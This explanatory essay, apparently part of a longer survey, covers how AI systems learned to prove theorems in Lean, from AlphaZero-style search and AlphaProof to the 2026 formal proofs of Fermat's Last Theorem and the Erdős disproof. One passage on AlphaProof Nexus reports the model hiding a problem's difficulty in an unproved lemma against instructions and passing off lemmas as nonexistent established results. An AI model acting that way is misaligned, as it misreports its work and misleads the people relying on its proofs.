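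Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma published in 2025, also generates the statements. A single model writes a statement related to a known theorem, then tries to prove the new statement. Training favours new statements that the model can prove only occasionally, so the statements get harder as the model improves. On a large set of translated problems, STP proved about twice as many statements as earlier work with expert iteration.

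This is the closest formal proof came to a Go program playing against itself. But a statement can be hard only because it is long and awkward, and Lean's check does not show whether the statement was worth proving.

Leang and colleagues tried a version that took less computation. A model rewrote each of their 800,000 examples into the same kinds of variants that they had made of miniF2F's problems, and their prover wrote one proof for each variant. They skipped the Lean check, which left them with about two million examples. Lean accepted 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000. They had knowingly trained on a set in which about one proof in eight was wrong, and the resulting prover still set a record.

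### The formalisations of 2026

In May 2026, less than a week after OpenAI announced its disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the company Logical Intelligence sent Buzzard a conditional formal version. As Buzzard explains in his July blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the company had proved in Lean that the disproof follows from a deep theorem of number theory. Nobody had formalised that theorem, which takes more than 100 pages to prove.

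On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a formal proof that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. He had guided the company's new model, Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Mathlib's contributors had taken nine years to write about twice as much.

The formal statement also needed care, because when the plane is written in Lean as pairs of real numbers, the default distance between two points is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. With that distance, the conjecture is easy to disprove. If half of the n points are on the left side of a unit square and half are on the right, every left-right pair is exactly one unit apart. That gives n²/4 pairs, far more than Erdős's conjecture allows. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison specifies the ordinary distance and explicitly rules out Lean's default.

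Fermat's Last Theorem followed in August. The AI company Anthropic had dozens of copies of Claude work on it for 11 days, and they produced 13 million lines of Lean. Even if Wiles's paper had 50 lines a page, that would be about 2,000 lines of Lean for each line of the paper. Much of the difference comes from background that Wiles could cite. The finished proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems, and a comparator confirmed that its main statement matches the one in Mathlib.

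Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026) says its lab at Columbia University helped build. Prove2Me keeps every theorem statement, with a description in ordinary language, in a graph that shows which statements depend on which, so an agent can see what still needs a proof and what it can reuse.

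Agents also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the last day one agent approved a false lemma, and another caught the error by working out a specific case. Lean would have rejected any proof of the lemma, but agents could have spent days looking for one.

Buzzard had not expected any of this so soon. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) still described his project as a five-year plan in June 2025, eight months after it began. He later recalled that formalising the number theory behind the Erdős disproof "seemed like a fantasy" that year. He changed his mind when he ran Sol's code and found real proofs of hard theorems in it. By July, when a colleague sent him an AI-generated counterexample to a question of Alexander Grothendieck's, he refused to read the informal version and asked for Lean instead.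 The formal proof arrived four hours later, and he checked it in less than five minutes.

After Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT* (2026), another post on his blog. He told the company that AI-written formal proofs were now robust enough to build on. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said the result taught us nothing about mathematics. In October, he wrote in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) that he was extremely excited about the future of mathematics and that many of his colleagues were upset.

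### More data, or models that needed less of it

More formal data greatly improved specialised provers, and machines wrote most of it. Leang and colleagues' smallest model, with four billion parameters, scored 86.1% on miniF2F. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 167 times larger, had scored 82.4% with the same number of attempts. Leang and colleagues credit their training data for much of this result. That data came from other capable provers, so some of the small model's skill did too.

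The cause is less clear for general-purpose models like the one that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's account doesn't give the amount of Lean in that model's training, and companies can generate formal data privately. But these models had learned a great deal from code and informal mathematics, and they could correct their Lean as they worked, which suggests that they also needed fewer formal examples. On the ninth day of the Fermat run, for example, Lean rejected a file with a series of "Ambiguous term" errors. Claude worked out that Mathlib uses the name `Gamma` for two different things, and planned a fix. A model that can do this doesn't have to memorise every name and every change between versions, details that GPT-4 had got wrong.

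The huge AI-written libraries of 2026 can't explain the breakthrough, because models had to be good at Lean to write them. One of them, Tau Ceti, has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. These libraries may not be ideal training material either. Asher and Pellegrino compared four of them with Mathlib and two other human-written libraries. In the AI-written libraries, 14% to 37% of theorems and definitions were private, meaning no other file can use them, compared with 1% to 4% in the human-written ones. The AI-written proofs were also longer and established more facts inline instead of as reusable lemmas, though Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs does this too.

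Human-written formal proofs remained scarce, but machine-made examples eased the shortage, and by 2026 the best models could work around what was left of it. They still built on human-written Lean. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, uses Mathlib throughout, and 106 of its files are adapted from Buzzard's project and one other.

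## A search with unlimited moves and no opponent

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned Go without studying any human games, so a shortage of human examples need not limit a program. Its neural network had two outputs: a policy, which gave each legal move a probability of being worth trying, and a value, which estimated who would win from the current position. Monte Carlo tree search used both to explore one line of play after another, favouring moves that the policy rated highly or that had worked well so far, and updating its estimates after each line. AlphaZero used this search to play against itself, and its developers trained the network to predict the winners and the moves the search had favoured. The improved network strengthened the search, which produced better games for training.

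Proving a theorem in Lean looks like a similar game. The remaining goals are the position, the tactics are the moves, and the kernel checks whether the player has won. But a Go player has at most 362 possible moves, while a prover has an unlimited number. A prover also has no opponent to practise against.

### Why the moves never run out

A modest improvement in ranking tactics can replace an enormous amount of searching. Suppose a theorem needs a proof of 20 tactics, and 30 tactics look plausible at each step. That gives 30²⁰ possible sequences, about 3.5 × 10²⁹. A program that checked a million sequences a second would need about 10¹⁶ years to check them all. If a model always ranks the right tactic among its top four, only 4²⁰ sequences remain, about 10¹², and the same program finishes in under two weeks. If the right tactic is always in the top two, about a million sequences remain, and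 the search takes about a second.

Go also has far more possible games than any computer could check, but a proof has no fixed number of choices at each step, and the 30 in this calculation is only an assumption. In the even-number proof, the third tactic was `exists m + n`, but Lean would also have accepted `exists a`, `exists m + n + 1`, `exists 7 * b` and endless other expressions. A step can also introduce any lemma or definition. Euclid's proof depends on the product of the listed primes plus 1, a number that appears nowhere in the theorem. The number of choices also grows as a proof gets longer. In *Peano* (2022), which tested a learning program on school algebra exercises, each new object in a solution allowed further constructions.

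GPT-f dealt with this by sampling a short list of steps from a language model. That makes the search finite, but if the right step isn't on the list, searching further down the tree won't find it. Some of the list is also wasted. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) measured this waste in their own small prover. In one typical run, 18% of the otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal the search was already trying to prove. At 32% of the states, the model repeated some of its own suggestions, which left fewer tactics to try.

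### Symbolic provers and the Robbins conjecture

Symbolic provers had a clever way to avoid guessing terms. In 1965 John Alan Robinson introduced resolution, a single rule that a program applies over and over. To prove a theorem, the program assumes that the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction. To prove that 12 is even, for example, it might start with three statements:

1. Either x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even.
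2. 12 is a multiple of 4.
3. 12 is not even (the assumption).

Resolution combines two statements when part of one contradicts part of the other. Statements 1 and 3 clash if x is 12, and combining them leaves "12 is not a multiple of 4". That contradicts statement 2, so 12 must be even. The program left x open until matching two statements required a value, so it never had to guess 12.

Jiang and colleagues explain that if a statement in first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is") follows from the axioms, a resolution search that skips no possibility is guaranteed to find the contradiction eventually. The guarantee sets no limit on how long this takes, and if the statement doesn't follow, the search may run forever.

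Superposition extends this approach to equations. If a program knows that f(a) = b, it can replace f(a) with b inside any other statement. To avoid endless loops, it puts all expressions in a fixed order and only replaces larger ones with smaller ones. Provers such as E and Vampire use superposition.

Their most famous success was the Robbins conjecture. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to produce all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the equations say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

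n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x,

where x + y means "x or y" and n(x) means "not x". Mathematicians including Alfred Tarski worked on the question without success. In October 1996 William McCune's program EQP, which used a close relative of superposition, proved the conjecture at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States after about eight days of computing.

The Robbins conjecture suited this kind of search because it had only three equations and a handful of symbols. An ordinary undergraduate problem about continuous functions is easier for a person, but it relies on definitions and theorems about sets, real numbers and limits. A prover that starts with 10,000 such facts has about 50 million pairs to consider combining in its first round, and each successful combination adds another fact. The prover has no way to tell which consequences are interesting. Many problems also need induction,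 and matching statements does not reveal which claim to prove by induction. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool passes goals to symbolic provers. "Draft, Sketch, and Prove" reported in 2022 that Sledgehammer alone proved only about 10% of the school and undergraduate problems in the test half of miniF2F.

### Choosing lemmas from the library

Before Sledgehammer calls a symbolic prover, it selects facts that seem relevant, because the whole library would overwhelm the search. Learned provers need this premise selection too, since Mathlib's theorems don't all fit into a model's input. From 2016, researchers trained neural networks to predict whether a theorem would help prove a given statement. A common modern design turns each goal and each theorem into a list of numbers. Training moves a goal's list closer to those of the theorems that existing proofs used at that step. For a new goal, the program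 retrieves the theorems with the nearest lists and gives them to the prover.

The selector can be larger than the prover. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) paired a prover of 1.7 billion parameters with a selector of 8 billion. The selector used less than 9% of the computing time, because choosing theorems from a list takes much less computation than writing tactics.

How much retrieval helps depends on what the model already knows. In *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026) gave five models theorems from Mathlib, a map of how 364 basic theorems and definitions relate to one another, both, or neither. None of this help raised any model's score on miniF2F by more than three percentage points, whereas training on Lean proofs raised scores by 33 to 38 points. With each kind of help, models solved some problems that they missed with the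 others, although part of that variety would come from making more attempts.

School contest problems need few theorems from the library, so miniF2F is a weak test of retrieval. *LAMP* (Srinivasan and Patawar, 2026) used 90 theorems written for the test in the combinatorics of words, a field that studies patterns in sequences of letters and that Mathlib did not cover. Specialised Lean provers proved between 1.1% and 8.9% of them, and a general-purpose model without help proved 58.9%. A general-purpose model given the field's definitions and lemmas, along with tools for planning and repairing proofs, proved 96.7%. The tools account for some of that gain, but the specialised provers' low scores suggest that they had learned Mathlib's contents more than a general skill in proving.

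### A curriculum in place of an opponent

In 2022, Polu and colleagues argued that applying game-playing methods directly to formal proof was unlikely to succeed because, unlike board games, it involves an infinite choice of moves and no self-play. When a Go program plays itself, its opponent is always exactly as good as it is, so the games get harder as the program improves. A theorem's difficulty is fixed, and if it is far too hard, the prover has no obvious way to make up easier theorems that lead towards it.

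"Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning" argued that the main purpose of self-play is to supply problems of the right difficulty, and that a varied list of statements could do the same. To test this, a program generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones at depths from 0 to 6. The prover was given proofs of only 100 easy examples. After several rounds of expert iteration, it had proved six of the 800 inequalities at the greatest depth. A copy that made the same attempts without retraining proved none of them.

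The team also translated 327 textbook and contest problems into Lean by hand. The prover solved 100 of them, and Polu and colleagues suspected the list had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. Before expert iteration, the prover had scored 33.6% on the test half of miniF2F with 64 attempts per problem. Expert iteration on Mathlib's statements alone raised the score to 35.2%, and adding the inequalities and the hand-translated problems raised it to 36.6%. The full run took about 2,000 days of computing on A100s, the leading AI chips of the time. The idea worked, but a few thousand narrow inequalities and 327 other problems were a poor substitute for the endless supply of games a Go program generates by playing itself.

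### HyperTree Proof Search

HyperTree Proof Search, which Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Meta published in 2022, adapted AlphaZero's search to the structure of proofs. A tactic can split one goal into several. Induction, for instance, splits a goal into proving the first case and proving that each case implies the next. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the method as a relative of Monte Carlo tree search that works on hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join a goal to all the subgoals a tactic creates.

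The search repeats three steps. It starts from the theorem and follows the most promising tactics down to a set of unproved subgoals. Next, it generates new tactics for each subgoal with the policy and runs them. Finally, it updates its estimates back up to the theorem. The value network estimates the chance of proving each goal. When a tactic creates several subgoals, the program multiplies their chances. If the two halves of an induction have chances of 0.9 and 0.5, the tactic's estimated chance is 0.45.

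Lample and colleagues reported that this search proved 65.4% of held-out Metamath theorems, compared with about 56% for GPT-f. When they let the prover keep training on the proofs it found while working on those same theorems, it proved 82.6%. It had the theorems' statements but not their human proofs. Learning during the search added about 17 points, more than the prover's initial lead of about 9 points over GPT-f.

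### AlphaProof, step by step

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in November 2025, followed the same plan with far more computation and problems. Its policy was a language model first trained, as Chen and Jiang describe, to imitate the steps in human-written Lean proofs. Its value function estimated how much of the proof remained.

Wang and colleagues built their open prover on AlphaProof's design, and their code shows how such a search weighs these two outputs. At each state it picks the tactic with the highest score, where

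score = γᵈ + c · p · √N / (1 + n).

Here d is the estimated number of tactics still needed after this one, and γ is a constant below 1. If γ is 0.9, a tactic that leaves two more to go gets 0.81 from the first term, and one that leaves ten gets 0.35. In the second term, p is the policy's probability for the tactic, N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has followed this tactic, and c sets how much the search explores. A tactic with a high p gets a high score at first, but loses this advantage if the search keeps following it.

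A Go program searches, makes a move, and then searches again from the new position. A prover never has to commit to a move. It runs one long search for the whole theorem and can return to an early state to ask for tactics that it hadn't considered. AlphaProof's search did this through progressive sampling, which requests new suggestions at a state only while

M ≤ C · Nᵅ,

where M is the number of requests so far, N is again the number of visits, and C and α are constants. With C = 1 and α = 0.5, a state that the search has visited 100 times will have had about 10 requests. Promising states therefore get a longer list of moves, and the search spends little on the rest.

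When a tactic splits a goal, the search handles the subgoals separately and gives priority to the one that looks hardest. If one subgoal needs an estimated three more steps and the other eight, the search bases the value of the whole goal on the eight. Proving the easier subgoal first would be wasted effort if the harder one is impossible. Subgoals are like the opponent's replies in Go, since a winning plan needs an answer to every one. However, the search can't always separate them. If a theorem states that a number with two properties exists, both subgoals concern the same unknown number, and a choice that satisfies one may make the other impossible to prove.

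AlphaProof's training problems came from autoformalization. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of the company's Gemini model translated about one million informal problems into Lean. AlphaProof then spent several weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements. Because disproofs also counted, a problem mistranslated into a false statement could still provide a useful example. Kripner and Straka, whose prover closely follows AlphaProof's, report that AlphaProof returned less often to theorems it had proved several times in a row or had never proved. This kept most of its practice near the limit of its ability, as self-play does in Go.

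For very difficult problems, AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated variations of the problem, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs until it could solve the original. Some variations were easier than the original, so they provided the easier problems that Polu and colleagues had found no obvious way to generate. In Rute and Josephson (2024), a discussion on the Lean community's chat site, Jason Rute, who co-developed the PACT training method, knew of only one earlier paper that had used reinforcement learning to prove a single theorem. He thought that such training, though it took a lot of computation, was probably more efficient than existing methods for a prover that would spend hours or days on one problem.

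### The 2024 Olympiad and what the search contributed

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was 28 points, one short of gold.

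The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for the others, while contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours. Wieser and Buzzard (2024) discussed the result on the same chat site on the day of the announcement, in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. Buzzard jokingly asked whether a system could claim a silver medal after taking three days on a problem, and noted that students would also solve far more in that time. He still congratulated the team on beating the previous best by a wide margin.

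Google DeepMind did not break the score down by component in its announcement, but similar provers built by others give some idea of how much each component contributed. Kripner and Straka trained a small network from scratch and proved 50.8% of the problems in miniF2F's test half, with 16 attempts per problem. They estimate that HyperTree Proof Search used about 90 times as much computation as their prover, and AlphaProof more than 10,000 times as much. By these estimates, AlphaProof used over 100 times as much computation as HyperTree Proof Search, so its better results can't be attributed to a better search alone.

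Wang and colleagues started from a language model that Alibaba had trained on a huge amount of text. After about 60 days of A100 time for reinforcement learning, their prover scored 79.9% with 32 attempts. That is about 3% of the compute Polu and colleagues used in 2022 to reach 36.6%, not counting the compute used to train Alibaba's model. Wang and colleagues' prover solved only 21 of 660 university-level problems on PutnamBench.

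A strong starting model may also make an elaborate search less important. Kripner and Straka point to BFS-Prover, which reached 73% on miniF2F with simple best-first search, the kind GPT-f used. Its developers argued that best-first search can beat Monte Carlo tree search when paired with a large pretrained model. Nobody has settled whether the same holds for provers that have a trained value network and split goals into separate searches.

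### Searching for proofs of open problems

By 2026 researchers were using formal search on unsolved problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus and tested four versions of it. In the basic version, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately. Each one edits a Lean file, reads Lean's errors and tries again. If the proof still has gaps at the end of a session, the model writes notes for the next session on what it learned.

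The full version also lets the model ask AlphaProof to prove or disprove a particular unproved step, and lets the copies share a collection of partial proofs. Lean can't rank partial proofs, because a proof is either complete or not. A cheaper Gemini model therefore compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and a program turns the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The ratings guide which partial proofs to continue, much as the value network guides a tree search.

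The team ran the full version on all 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems that were then in a public collection. It proved nine, and cost a few hundred dollars per problem. Aarhus University, where one of the team works, puts the running time at hours or days. Because most of the searches failed, the cost per proof was much higher than the cost per problem. At $300 each, all 353 searches would cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement proved. The same system also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences from an online encyclopedia.

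Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the nine solved statements to the simpler versions. The basic version proved all nine when they ran it 100 times on each. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, but about twice as expensive on most of the others. AlphaProof's tree search alone proved none of the nine, and neither did the basic version with smaller Gemini models. The test favoured the full version, which had already solved these problems, and this makes the basic version's success more striking. The team had chosen the full version because simple loops were doing poorly on competition problems when they planned the study. They credit the improvement in simple loops since then to better language models combined with Lean's feedback.

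When the model failed, it often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other cases it left a lemma unproved and described it as an established result from the literature, but no such result existed. Such a lemma might have fooled someone reading an informal proof, but Lean counted any proof that relied on one as unfinished.

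*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, took the simple approach further. Its loop gives a model quick access to Lean and to tools for searching Mathlib, but doesn't tell it how to divide up or search for a proof. It beat the full version of AlphaProof Nexus on five of the Erdős problems, at the same cost and with the same language model. On 100 research conjectures that people had already solved informally, AlphaProof had proved 50. A cheap open-weight model in the new loop matched that for less than $0.30 per problem, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved 78.

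The loop's design mattered as well as its simplicity. Gemini 3 Flash trailed Claude Opus 4.5 in another simple loop but overtook it in this one. A model that revises its own proof is still searching, but it chooses what to try next by reasoning about what went wrong instead of following a formula. The earlier arithmetic suggests that this can work because a model with good enough ideas needs to try very few of them. Kripner and Straka still consider it an open question whether tree search with small models can compete with this approach when given the same amount of computation.

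Competition problems had become very cheap to solve. *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service, reported an average cost of $0.17 per PutnamBench problem, including failed attempts. Open problems remained much harder, even for the strongest models. Moalla and colleagues ran their loop on 236 open statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it settled eight. It also found mistakes in the collection. For example, the Poincaré conjecture has been proved, but the collection's version lacked one of the assumptions, and the loop easily disproved it.

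In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Tom Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, question how much such counts mean. They point out that the nine statements from AlphaProof Nexus belong to only seven problems, and that the proofs unambiguously resolved four of these. The public collection included parts and variants of problems, and volunteers had formalised whatever they liked. Bloom instead chose 68 open conjectures for their interest and apparent difficulty, and they gave five AI models up to $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

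| Search | Open statements tried | Settled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 236 | 8 | 3.4% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, each of four other models | 68 | 0 | 0% |

The statements differ so much in difficulty that these percentages can't be used to rank the systems. The percentages may also understate the models' mathematical ability. Adamczewski and Bloom accepted only complete Lean proofs, so a model could find a correct argument and still fail because the argument relied on a standard theorem that Mathlib lacked. Proving that theorem in Lean could take more work than the new argument.

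## Long proofs and the compounding of small errors

Every extra step in a formal proof is another chance to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough for Lean to reject the proof. Suppose a proof has n steps and a prover gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent of one another, then

chance of success = pⁿ.

| Chance of getting a step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
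|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0.004% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 693 steps |

A prover that gets 95% of its steps right would finish only about 8% of 50-step proofs. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the chance of success, e^(−εn), where ε is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps. Since εn is the average number of errors per proof, a reliable prover has to average well under one. Small improvements therefore matter most when a prover is already accurate, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues about long tasks in general. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% lets a prover write proofs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

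The way small errors compound over long proofs helps explain why GPT-f did so much worse on miniF2F in Metamath than in Lean. An average nine-digit division takes 93 steps in Metamath, and a prover with a 99% chance of getting each step right would complete all of them only 39% of the time.

A checker that catches mistakes as they happen should solve the problem. If the prover can try each step up to k times, the chance of success becomes

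(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ.

If each try at a step has a 0.8 chance of success, a prover with one try per step would finish about 0.001% of 50-step proofs. With four tries per step, it would finish about 92%. In 2020, GPT-f made 32 suggestions for each goal, and Metamath rejected every illegal one, so by this calculation GPT-f should have proved almost everything.

### Legal steps that lead nowhere

The calculation is too optimistic because a proof assistant catches illegal steps but not dead ends, such as `exists a` in the even-number proof. Suppose that 80% of a prover's suggestions are right, 10% are illegal, and 10% are legal but useless. Retrying gets rid of the illegal ones, which leaves eight right steps for every useless one. The chance of taking 50 right steps in a row is then (8/9)⁵⁰, or about 0.3%. Even if only 2% of the suggestions were legal but useless and 18% were illegal, the chance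 would be about 29%.

Asperti and colleagues also argued in 2025 that a proof assistant can check whether a tactic applies, but not whether it helps to complete the proof. *MathAdv* (2026), which examined how provers fail, concluded that they still needed to get better at recognising whether each step makes progress.

One partial remedy is to test the new goal before trying to prove it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built a step-by-step prover for Isabelle that runs two counterexample finders after each step. A tool like this would reject a + b = 2a, the goal left by `exists a`, by trying a = 2 and b = 4. The prover also repairs rejected steps and calls Sledgehammer if its search fails. It proved up to 77.6% of test theorems about seL4, a small, secure operating system, compared with less than 10% for an earlier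 fine-tuned model. But counterexamples only expose false goals, so they can't catch a step that leaves a true goal harder than the one before it.

### Where the model is too gloomy or too hopeful

The formula pⁿ also assumes that every step is equally risky. In the even-number proof, only one of the four tactics needed an idea. If 45 of 50 steps are certain and the other five each have an 80% chance of being right, the proof succeeds 33% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models in general. It estimates that only 5% to 10% of the tokens in a long text depend on distant context, so a few decisions determine reliability.

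A theorem usually has many proofs, and a prover that takes a wrong turn can go back. The formula also assumes a single correct path, so it underestimates the chance of success.

Errors aren't independent either, which can lower success on long tasks further. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 runs by AI agents on tasks of different lengths. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of the short tasks. With independent errors, it should have completed about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to persist with a wrong idea. But the average for all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, a smaller drop than the same calculation predicts.

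Data on formal proofs also show a slower decline. *ITPEval* (2026) had models translate proofs from one proof assistant to another, and each doubling of a proof's length roughly halved the success rate. Under pⁿ, doubling the length squares the success rate. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would fall to 0.07% on proofs eight times as long, whereas the observed halving would leave it at 5%. Pooling easy and hard proofs flattens such a curve, so the formula could still hold for any single proof, but it is a poor guide to how models perform across a whole collection.

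### Checking whole lemmas

The checker is more useful if the prover divides a proof into lemmas and checks each one when it is complete. For a 50-step proof with p = 0.95, four attempts at the whole proof give a 27% chance of at least one success. If the prover instead splits the proof into ten lemmas of five steps and makes up to four attempts at each, its chance of proving all ten is 97%. It writes no more steps in total, but it keeps each lemma that passes the check instead of starting the whole proof again.

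Checking each lemma in Lean also deals with useless steps inside it, because Lean accepts a lemma only once its proof reaches the conclusion. The prover still has to choose lemmas that are true and that together prove the theorem.

In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had a language model choose a proof's intermediate claims. A person or a model first drafts an informal proof. OpenAI's Codex then turns the draft into an Isabelle sketch that states these claims but leaves gaps for their proofs. Finally, Sledgehammer and 11 common tactics try to fill each gap.

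One problem they solved this way, from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to show that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) can never be simplified. The sketch contained these two claims:

1. 21n + 4 = (14n + 3) + (7n + 1)
2. 14n + 3 = 2(7n + 1) + 1

Any number that divides both the fraction's numerator and denominator also divides 7n + 1, by the first step, and therefore divides 1, by the second. Each gap was easy enough for the symbolic tools to fill.

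Sledgehammer and the tactics alone proved 20.9% of miniF2F's test half. With sketches based on human drafts, the score rose to 39.3%, and drafts by Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, did almost as well. The score dropped to 30.3% when Codex had to write complete proofs instead of leaving gaps, and to 34.0% when it worked without informal drafts. So both parts of the method helped, but filling the gaps with symbolic tools helped more.

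A draft didn't have to be correct to lead to a formal proof. The team checked 50 Minerva drafts that had led to one, and 21 were wrong or nonsensical. In 13 of those cases the symbolic tools mostly found the proof themselves, and in the other eight Codex left out or corrected the mistakes. The method's weak point was the gaps, because a single gap that Sledgehammer couldn't fill made the whole attempt fail. With human drafts, the method found almost nothing new after about 70 attempts per problem. A Minerva model nearly nine times larger solved no more problems, which suggests that better drafts were no longer enough.

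### Training a prover to plan

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the symbolic tools with a learned prover and used the results as training data. A large general-purpose model reasoned about each problem in ordinary language and wrote a Lean outline, with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof. A prover with seven billion parameters then tried to prove each lemma, and could use the earlier ones to do so.

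The team looked for problems that the small prover could not solve as a whole, though it could prove each of their lemmas. They joined the lemma proofs into a complete proof of each problem, added the large model's reasoning, and trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the result. The new model planned and wrote the entire proof itself. At first its proofs often departed from its plans, so early in the next stage of training the team penalised proofs that left out planned lemmas.

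Ren and colleagues did not test a version trained without the lemmas. Their nearest comparison is between the model with and without written reasoning. With 32 attempts per problem, it scored 82.4% on miniF2F with reasoning and 73.8% without. Even with 8,192 attempts, the version without reasoning reached only 78.3%. On PutnamBench, the model solved 49 problems with reasoning and 16 without, given 1,024 attempts at each. The reasoning made its output about nine times longer, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation rather than planning.

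Planning was not enough for the hardest problems. Even with 8,192 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved only half of the 20 Olympiad problems in miniF2F's test set. It also solved just 12 of 77 combinatorics problems, which often introduce new definitions.

### Repairing failed proofs

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 still started again whenever Lean rejected a proof. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to repair its proofs instead. The model writes a whole proof, and Lean checks it. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages along with its earlier proof and reasoning, and writes a new version.

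Two rounds of repair raised the larger model's miniF2F score from 88.1% to 90.4%, with 32 attempts per problem. On PutnamBench, where there was more room to improve, the number of solved problems rose from 43 to 57. With up to five rounds and a longer memory, the model scored 92.7% on miniF2F using at most 192 proofs per problem (32 attempts with five repairs each). It scored 92.2% with 8,192 fresh attempts, so repair was far more efficient than starting again. Scores fell significantly when the team removed Lean's error messages but still let the model revise, which shows that the improvement came partly from those messages and not only from extra tries.

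Repair works best when a proof is nearly right. Even with more attempts, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved only 86 of PutnamBench's 644 problems.

### Keeping lemmas for later

ByteDance's Seed-Prover combined lemmas with repair. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes how the model writes and proves lemmas before the main theorem. The lemmas Lean accepts go into a shared pool, and later attempts can use them even if the attempt that produced them failed.

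Developers can run the prover at three levels of effort:

- **Light:** The model repairs each proof 8 to 16 times. This solved one 2022 Olympiad problem that had otherwise needed 8,192 attempts.
- **Medium:** The model also works separately on difficult lemmas that it could not prove during the main attempt. Some of the finished proofs were over 1,000 lines long.
- **Heavy:** The model starts with about 5,000 guesses about the problem, such as that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each one and puts the proven ones in the pool. After several days, it uses a few hundred of the most promising lemmas to attack the main theorem.

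ByteDance's prover solved 201 of 657 PutnamBench problems at light effort, and medium effort brought the total to 331. Medium effort also used more computation, so the gain doesn't show how much working on lemmas separately helped. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, ByteDance's systems solved four of the six problems by the deadline and a fifth afterwards. Lemmas that the model had rarely proved were often crucial to the final proof. Combinatorics was still a weakness, and the model solved only 30 of 100 problems on a specialised test.

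Seed-Prover's successor checks with Lean after each lemma. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) argues that step-by-step provers consult Lean too often and whole-proof provers too rarely. Dividing the work also helped general-purpose models. Srinivasan and Patawar found that their system for the combinatorics of words scored about 12 percentage points lower without separate agents for planning proofs and writing the Lean code.

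### Why programs were more forgiving

Programs are long too, and one wrong character can break them. Asperti and colleagues asked why models were still better at code than at proofs, and argued that training on more formal proofs would not have closed the gap. They attributed most of the gap to what happens after a mistake.

A flawed program often still runs. A sorting program that fails only on empty lists will pass most of its tests, and the failed test shows where to look. Programmers can often fix one fault without touching the rest, and many versions of a program produce the same correct output. A system can therefore improve a program gradually, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve did when it found faster ways to multiply matrices through a series of small changes.

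A proof that contains an error does not establish its theorem. One bad tactic can create goals unrelated to the intended argument, and the resulting error may appear many lines later. Asperti and colleagues concluded that failed proofs gave models little information about how to improve.

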